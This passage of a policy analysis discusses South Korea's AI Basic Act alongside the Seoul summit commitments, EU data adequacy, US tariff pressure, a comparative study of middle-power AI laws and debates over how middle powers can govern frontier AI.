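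The state model programme began six months after the Assembly passed the Act, so it did not shape the Act. The American control on HBM came six days after the Assembly's committee approved the merged bill, so it does not explain that approval. The objections that the press reported from the Judiciary Committee that month concerned inspections, defence and copyright, not chips. Memory exports may have made legislators cautious about regulating AI, but this is only an inference. Any claim that the chipmakers asked for weak duties is also an inference, and weak duties would matter little to companies that sell memory and not AI services.

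MSIT wrote the enforcement decree between early 2025 and January 2026, while it was choosing and funding the first five teams. It set a compute threshold about eight times higher than a team could reach with its later allotment of GPUs, and added two conditions that a Korean model could easily fail to meet. MSIT said it based the number on the thresholds in the EU and California, and California's is the same. That is enough to explain the choice. But if MSIT had chosen the EU's threshold of 10^25 instead, a state-funded team that used its allotment well would have crossed it.

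## What Korea's choices show about global coordination

No treaty specified which threshold MSIT should set for frontier models. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, does not single out such models, and Korea did not help negotiate it. In its international work on AI, Korea has mostly hosted meetings, signed non-binding texts and tested models with other countries.

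### The Seoul summit and what followed

Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England. Participants met mostly online, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a blog post by the law firm Freshfields. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, a general promise to cooperate. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the United States and Japan among them, but not China.

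The companies' promises were more specific. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, two Korean companies (Naver and Samsung) and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. The total had grown to 20 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

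AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the companies' promises under three outcomes. The companies would manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders about their approach. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

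The companies have kept these promises in part. Naver published its framework within weeks. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published policy in 2025, so a good number of signatories had not published one, although this was the only promise outsiders could easily check. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to test, because each company sets its own limits and judges whether its model has exceeded them. Critics had reason for doubt from the start, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that, by late April 2024, three of the four developers that had promised at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release had not yet done so.

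California has since turned part of the Seoul commitments into law by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Korean law requires developers to submit their safety results to the science minister but not to publish them. None of the three teams left in Korea's state model programme signed the commitments, but MSIT could require them to publish a framework as a condition of its funding.

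The summit also led to a network of state AI safety institutes. Ten members, including Korea, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, a week before Korea opened its own institute. Members have since jointly tested models in several languages and, in 2025, tested how models perform as agents. But the network cannot require companies to hand over their models. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" half a year after the United States had removed it from its own institute's name.

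In 2025 Korea chaired APEC, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. The leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at Gyeongju on 1 November, covering innovation, skills and infrastructure. The United States and China both agreed to it, which is unusual for a text on AI at that level. It helped that the initiative creates no duties for either country and contains no commitments for frontier developers.

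Korea's position abroad in 2026 resembled its position at home. The science minister rejected a slowdown in September, when the heads of leading developers were calling for one. The AI Safety Institute wants access to foreign models before their release and wants other countries to accept its test results, but Korea has announced no agreement on either. An October 2025 technology agreement with the United States has the more modest aim of having the two countries' institutes cooperate on measurement and standards.

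### The reward for matching European privacy law

Korea has already revised its data protection law with the European Commission's approval in mind, and this made it easier for companies to send personal data from Europe to Korea. European law requires safeguards when a company sends Europeans' personal data abroad. Usually the company signs a standard contract with the recipient and checks whether the other country's law could undermine that contract. It can skip these steps if the Commission has found the country's protection adequate.

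Adequacy talks between the European Commission and Korea began in 2017, and the lack of an independent privacy regulator was a main obstacle until Korea overhauled PIPA in 2020. Korea also accepted extra rules for data arriving from Europe, which the PIPC issued as a binding notice. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on 17 December 2021, leaving out some data, such as credit information that the Financial Services Commission supervises. In September 2025 the PIPC recognised the EU's data protection in return.

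The European Commission's adequacy decision lets a Korean game company store its European players' data in Seoul without a special contract. It also gives Korea a lasting reason to stay close to European law, because the Commission reviews the decision from time to time and can withdraw it. A review will probably cover the AI special provision, which lets the PIPC set aside purpose limitation, a principle also found in EU law.

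Korea would not gain anything comparable by matching the EU's AI law. The EU's AI Act applies to any system sold in Europe, wherever it was built, so a Korean maker of hiring software must meet its requirements in full to sell there, whatever Korean law requires. If the National Assembly had copied the EU's high-risk list, Korean exporters would have had less new paperwork but no easier access to the European market. The act allows agreements under which foreign bodies can certify products for Europe, but Korea has no such agreement for AI.

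The European Commission can ask for changes to Korean data protection law in exchange for allowing personal data to flow freely from the EU, which Korean companies want. In AI, it controls only access to the EU market, and it can set conditions for that access whatever Korean law requires.

### American trade pressure

The United States has pushed Korean digital rules in the other direction, with tariffs as the threat. The main documents of the past year are these:

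- **November 2025:** In a joint fact sheet on trade, Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on online platforms and network fees, which are payments from content companies to internet providers. It also promised to make it easier to send data abroad.
- **31 March 2026:** USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, submitted its annual report on foreign trade barriers. It repeated complaints about Korea's platform bill, its network fees and its limits on exporting location data, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier*. It also had a new section on computing for AI, which objected that MSIT had let only Korean companies bid to supply GPUs and cloud services in May 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports.
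- **July 2026:** The House Judiciary Committee, which had looked into Korea's investigation of the retailer Coupang, called Korean regulation discriminatory towards American businesses. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* adds that USTR had received a petition about Coupang in January but had not opened a case.
- **Early November 2026:** American business groups wrote to USTR about three Korean bills, on platforms, telecoms and delivery fees. CCIA's *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation* is dated 2 November. Eighteen Republican members of the House also wrote that Korean digital rules could cost the American economy up to 525 billion dollars over ten years, as 정 (2026), in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까*, reports.
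- **25 November 2026:** USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on Korean goods, with a possible rise to 25 percent, because it found that state support had led to excess manufacturing capacity. One of its examples was a planned chip cluster in the south-west, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*.

The November finding rests on Section 301, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. The finding concerns factories, not AI rules, but 정 also cites a report that USTR is considering a separate Section 301 case on the digital rules of Korea, the EU and Australia.

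Washington has some reason to use tariff threats, because the trade agreement between the two countries handles such disputes badly. According to an American think tank report, summarised by the Taiwanese portal yam News in July, only governments can bring a dispute and the digital trade chapter is out of date. The competition chapter is not covered by binding dispute settlement. The think tank wants a new binding procedure for digital trade. That would be better for Korea than the present situation, in which a complaint about a delivery app can lead to a tariff on cars.

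CCIA (2026) welcomed Korea's steps to allow the export of detailed map data and its introduction of attorney-client privilege in official investigations, but still objects to the limits on foreign companies in public-sector cloud computing, to competition enforcement and to the platform bill. According to Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers*, an MSIT official defended the Korean-only tender of 2025 by pointing to special circumstances. But the ministry opened the 2026 round of GPU purchases to foreign companies. American pressure may explain the change, but so may the programme's growth, since a bigger programme benefits from more bidders.

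In other areas the government has held its position. In July the trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told Google, Apple and other companies in Washington that Korean digital laws did not target any country or firm (박, 2026, *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*). After the November finding, the trade ministry said it was not considering major changes to its industrial policy.

The AI Basic Act hardly figures in these complaints. American anger has focused on laws that cost American companies money, above all PIPA after the Coupang penalty, and the AI Basic Act's maximum fine of 30 million won is too small to cause much complaint in Washington. The International Trade Administration treats the Act as something American companies should check before they enter the market. MSIT promised the grace period in September 2025, two months before the joint fact sheet, and demands from Korean companies are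 enough to explain it.

The pressure could matter more for the revision of the Act. The duty to appoint a domestic representative falls mainly on large American companies, so US officials would see a higher fine for ignoring it as another rule against them. Legislators who think the fines are too low must now consider the risk of US tariffs as well as the objections of Korean industry.

### Counting what middle powers have written

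Korean officials and foreign lawyers have both described the AI Basic Act as a first of some kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better way to judge how unusual it is. The paper compares the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) with those of 19 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Brazil and Kenya.

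Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official texts and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. From these they extracted every provision in four areas: assessing serious risks; testing models; prohibiting uses and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search in one area found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

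The search found 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have none. The UK's binding provisions are in statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The sample leaves out China and the United States, including California's law on frontier developers. Within the sample, only the EU and Korea have risk-assessment duties that are in force, apply across the economy and bind AI providers. Schwab and colleagues also found that no other jurisdiction in the sample ties duties to a property of the model itself, as Article 32 does with its compute threshold. Korea is the more interesting of the two because no supranational law obliged it to act.

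The result describes the law correctly, but it makes Korea look stricter than it is. The government believed in January 2026 that no existing model met the conditions of Article 32, so the article's duties for frontier models may not have applied to anyone so far. Schwab and colleagues are also inconsistent about testing. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate models, but later count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. The abstract is more accurate, because Article 30 only calls for businesses to make efforts to have high-impact AI verified or certified before they offer it.

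They found incident reporting to be the weakest part of Korea's system. The only Korean provision they recorded is in voluntary guidelines for financial firms to report AI incidents that could threaten the financial system to their supervisor. The guidelines set no deadline or penalty. MSIT's draft notice on frontier models would fill part of the gap.

The study has several limits:

- It is a snapshot. Schwab and colleagues expect it to date within months, and Korea was already rewriting its Act when they closed the search.
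- It covers law on paper and cannot show whether companies comply. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so soft law may have more effect in Japan than a binding duty with paused fines has in Korea.
- Nobody on the team read Korean well enough to work without help. They used AI translation, translated the results back to catch errors, and sent disagreements to people.
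- They built their four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU covers them best.
- They counted one record per section of a text, so the 22 percent shows how common binding provisions are and not how much they demand.

### Japan, Taiwan and the EU's timetable

Japan and Taiwan have also passed AI laws, but Schwab and colleagues count neither as binding law on general-purpose AI. Japan's 2025 act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan's basic act on AI, passed in December 2025, sets out principles and leaves the rules to ministries. A non-binding Taiwanese classification framework now directs sector authorities to sort AI risks in 15 fields.

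| | South Korea | European Union | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | December 2024 | 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties on companies | Notices, labels, high-impact AI, frontier models | Bans, high-risk AI, labels, general-purpose models | To cooperate with government policy | None directly |
| Highest fine | 30 million won | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | None | None |
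| Position in December 2026 | Duties in force, fines paused | Most high-risk duties postponed, the rest largely in force | In force | In force, with ministries still working out details |

The EU's delay has put Korea ahead on timing. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the European duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Korea's duties for high-impact AI have applied since January 2026, so Korean companies will have had to comply for almost two years before a European bank faces equivalent duties.

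That experience could be Korea's most useful contribution to other countries. They could learn how many companies misjudge their own systems, how often human review is a formality, and which duties small firms cannot meet. But MSIT has not published figures on confirmations or announced any investigations, so for now other governments can copy its guidelines but cannot tell how well they work.

### Korea as a broker between blocs

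Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries like Korea can gain influence because AI systems are opaque. Even developers cannot fully explain a large model's output, so the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about their AI, and trust has to come from institutions that test, audit and certify. A country with technical skill and ties to both sides can run such institutions and translate between rival sets of rules. Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and describes Korea's strategy as delay and hedging. By putting off a final choice between the powers, Korea makes each of them reluctant to push it too far.

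Korea has had some success in bringing China and the United States together on AI. A Chinese developer and the leading American ones joined the Seoul commitments, and both governments agreed to the APEC initiative. Korea has strong reasons not to choose between the two countries, since more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024 and its security depends on the United States.

However, Tran's main evidence concerns chips, and much of it is now out of date. Tran treats the American waivers for Korean memory plants in China as a gain from hedging, but Washington has replaced those open-ended waivers with yearly approval. Tran also counts Korea's top-tier status under a January 2025 US chip export rule as a gain, but the US government abandoned the rule that May, before most of it applied.

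Tran gives the AI Basic Act one sentence, saying that its duties for high-impact AI raise Korea's credibility in international forums. The claim is plausible, but such credibility should affect how other countries behave, and no government has agreed to rely on a Korean test or certificate. A broker would also need to examine models from both sides, but Korea's AI Safety Institute has mostly tested Korean models and is still seeking access to the others. Singapore fits this part of the theory better because it has published testing tools that companies elsewhere can use.

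Tran adds that the pattern does not depend on what governments intend. This is a reasonable caution about motives, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because signing an American agreement counts as preserving Korea's options and waiting counts as hedging. The evidence supports the smaller claim that Korea can get rivals to sign the same text when the text requires little of them.

### Governing use instead of development

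In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build frontier models. If a foreign rule becomes a real burden, Leicht says, the developer can enlist the US administration against it. Technology rules could once spread abroad quietly while mid-level officials negotiated them, but AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht thinks middle powers should instead defend themselves against misuse, adapt their economies and pursue their own national interest. In a more hopeful companion piece, *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball say that middle powers can even lead in putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies.

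Much of the Korean evidence supports this. Article 32 has not visibly changed how any developer trains a model. By August 2026 only Anthropic had registered a domestic representative, although the duty costs almost nothing. The US government, by contrast, can stop a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Korean users lost access, and their government had no part in the decision. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump asked developers the same month to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Korea's institute has no such arrangement.

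The PIPC's record also fits Leicht's argument. It made DeepSeek stop sending Korean prompts to a Chinese cloud company, and it held OpenAI and Google accountable for how they handle users' conversations. In these cases it regulated the service Koreans use, and the companies could comply without retraining a model.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that most middle powers have in effect already followed Leicht's advice, because the great majority of their rules deal with use. Korea is an exception on paper. Leicht warns that rules on development use up a country's scarce leverage with Washington, but so far Korea seems to have lost very little. The American complaints of 2026 concern platforms, maps, chips and Coupang, not rules on AI development. Leicht could reply that Washington tolerates Article 32 because it has no effect, and only a case against an American developer would settle the matter.

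A harder problem for Leicht is that a country needs information about AI models to govern their use well. A start-up whose tool uses an American model to rank job applicants has to describe training data it has never seen. Korea's institute cannot judge whether an agent is safe for a Korean ministry unless it can test the underlying model. So a government that cares only about safe use still has reason to demand documents and access from developers. These demands are lighter than rules on how to train a model, and Korea would lose little by making them the core of Article 32.

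Leicht accepts that countries with a large role in the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. Korea is one of these countries because of its memory chips. In June 2026, Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that a frontier model built jointly by several middle powers would be promising but would probably not happen. Korea has since chosen to finance its own frontier model.

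Public purchasing shows how difficult joint action is. The Washington think tank Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, Korea and other middle powers open their public contracts to one another's AI companies, giving those companies a market large enough to grow in. Korea already directs state bodies to consider AI products first, but it uses this preference to build up domestic industry, and the Korean-only GPU tender drew an American complaint. If Japan and Europe gave their own companies the same advantage, Korean developers would face protected markets there instead of the shared market Brookings proposes.

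### Convergence without a treaty

A third view is that national rules can converge before governments agree on a treaty, as companies carry the same practices from one market to the next. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments about whether this works for AI. In data protection, companies rebuilt their systems to meet European law and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. The scholar Christoph thinks AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. Iradukunda points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for safety measures in the model itself. A company that signs the code would find it expensive to remove them for other countries, so the code becomes the minimum everywhere.

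Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU and Korea. The model is above the EU threshold, so the developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. It is below the Korean threshold, so Article 32 imposes no duties. If Iradukunda is right, Korean users still get the model made safer under EU rules. But MSIT does not receive the test results showing what the model can do, and nobody has to check whether the safeguards work in Korean.

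Korea's rules partly converge with those elsewhere. MSIT looked at European and Californian thresholds before setting its own, and it lets companies reuse assessments made for the EU. The voluntary Seoul commitments, Californian law and the European code all lead large developers to write a safety framework. A company can therefore prepare one set of documents and adapt it for Korea.

Korea and the EU still have different rules on who gets protection. Korea bans no AI uses, while the EU bans some. Human review can take a loan model out of Korea's high-impact class but not out of the EU's high-risk class. In 2025 and 2026 the two moved closer mainly by easing pressure on companies, as the EU postponed companies' duties and Korea paused its fines.

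Companies want the convergence to go further. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* that in October 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud company, presented Korea's first year, which put guidance ahead of punishment, as a reference case for other countries and called for rules based on international standards. AWS sells in all these markets and would save money if they had the same light rules, so its praise is weak evidence that the Korean approach protects anyone. Its argument for international standards is still sound, because Korean start-ups are less able than AWS to afford separate compliance work for each country.

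The privacy case suggests that governments would have a stronger reason to align their AI rules if they accepted each other's safety tests. If the EU accepted tests from Korea's institute, a Korean developer could test once for both markets, and Korea would have something to lose by weakening its rules. The adequacy decision took almost five years from the start of talks, and the Commission wanted Korea to have an independent regulator first. It might well ask for the same in AI. MSIT would be a difficult partner for such an agreement because it runs the institute and also funds the Korean developers whose models the institute tests.
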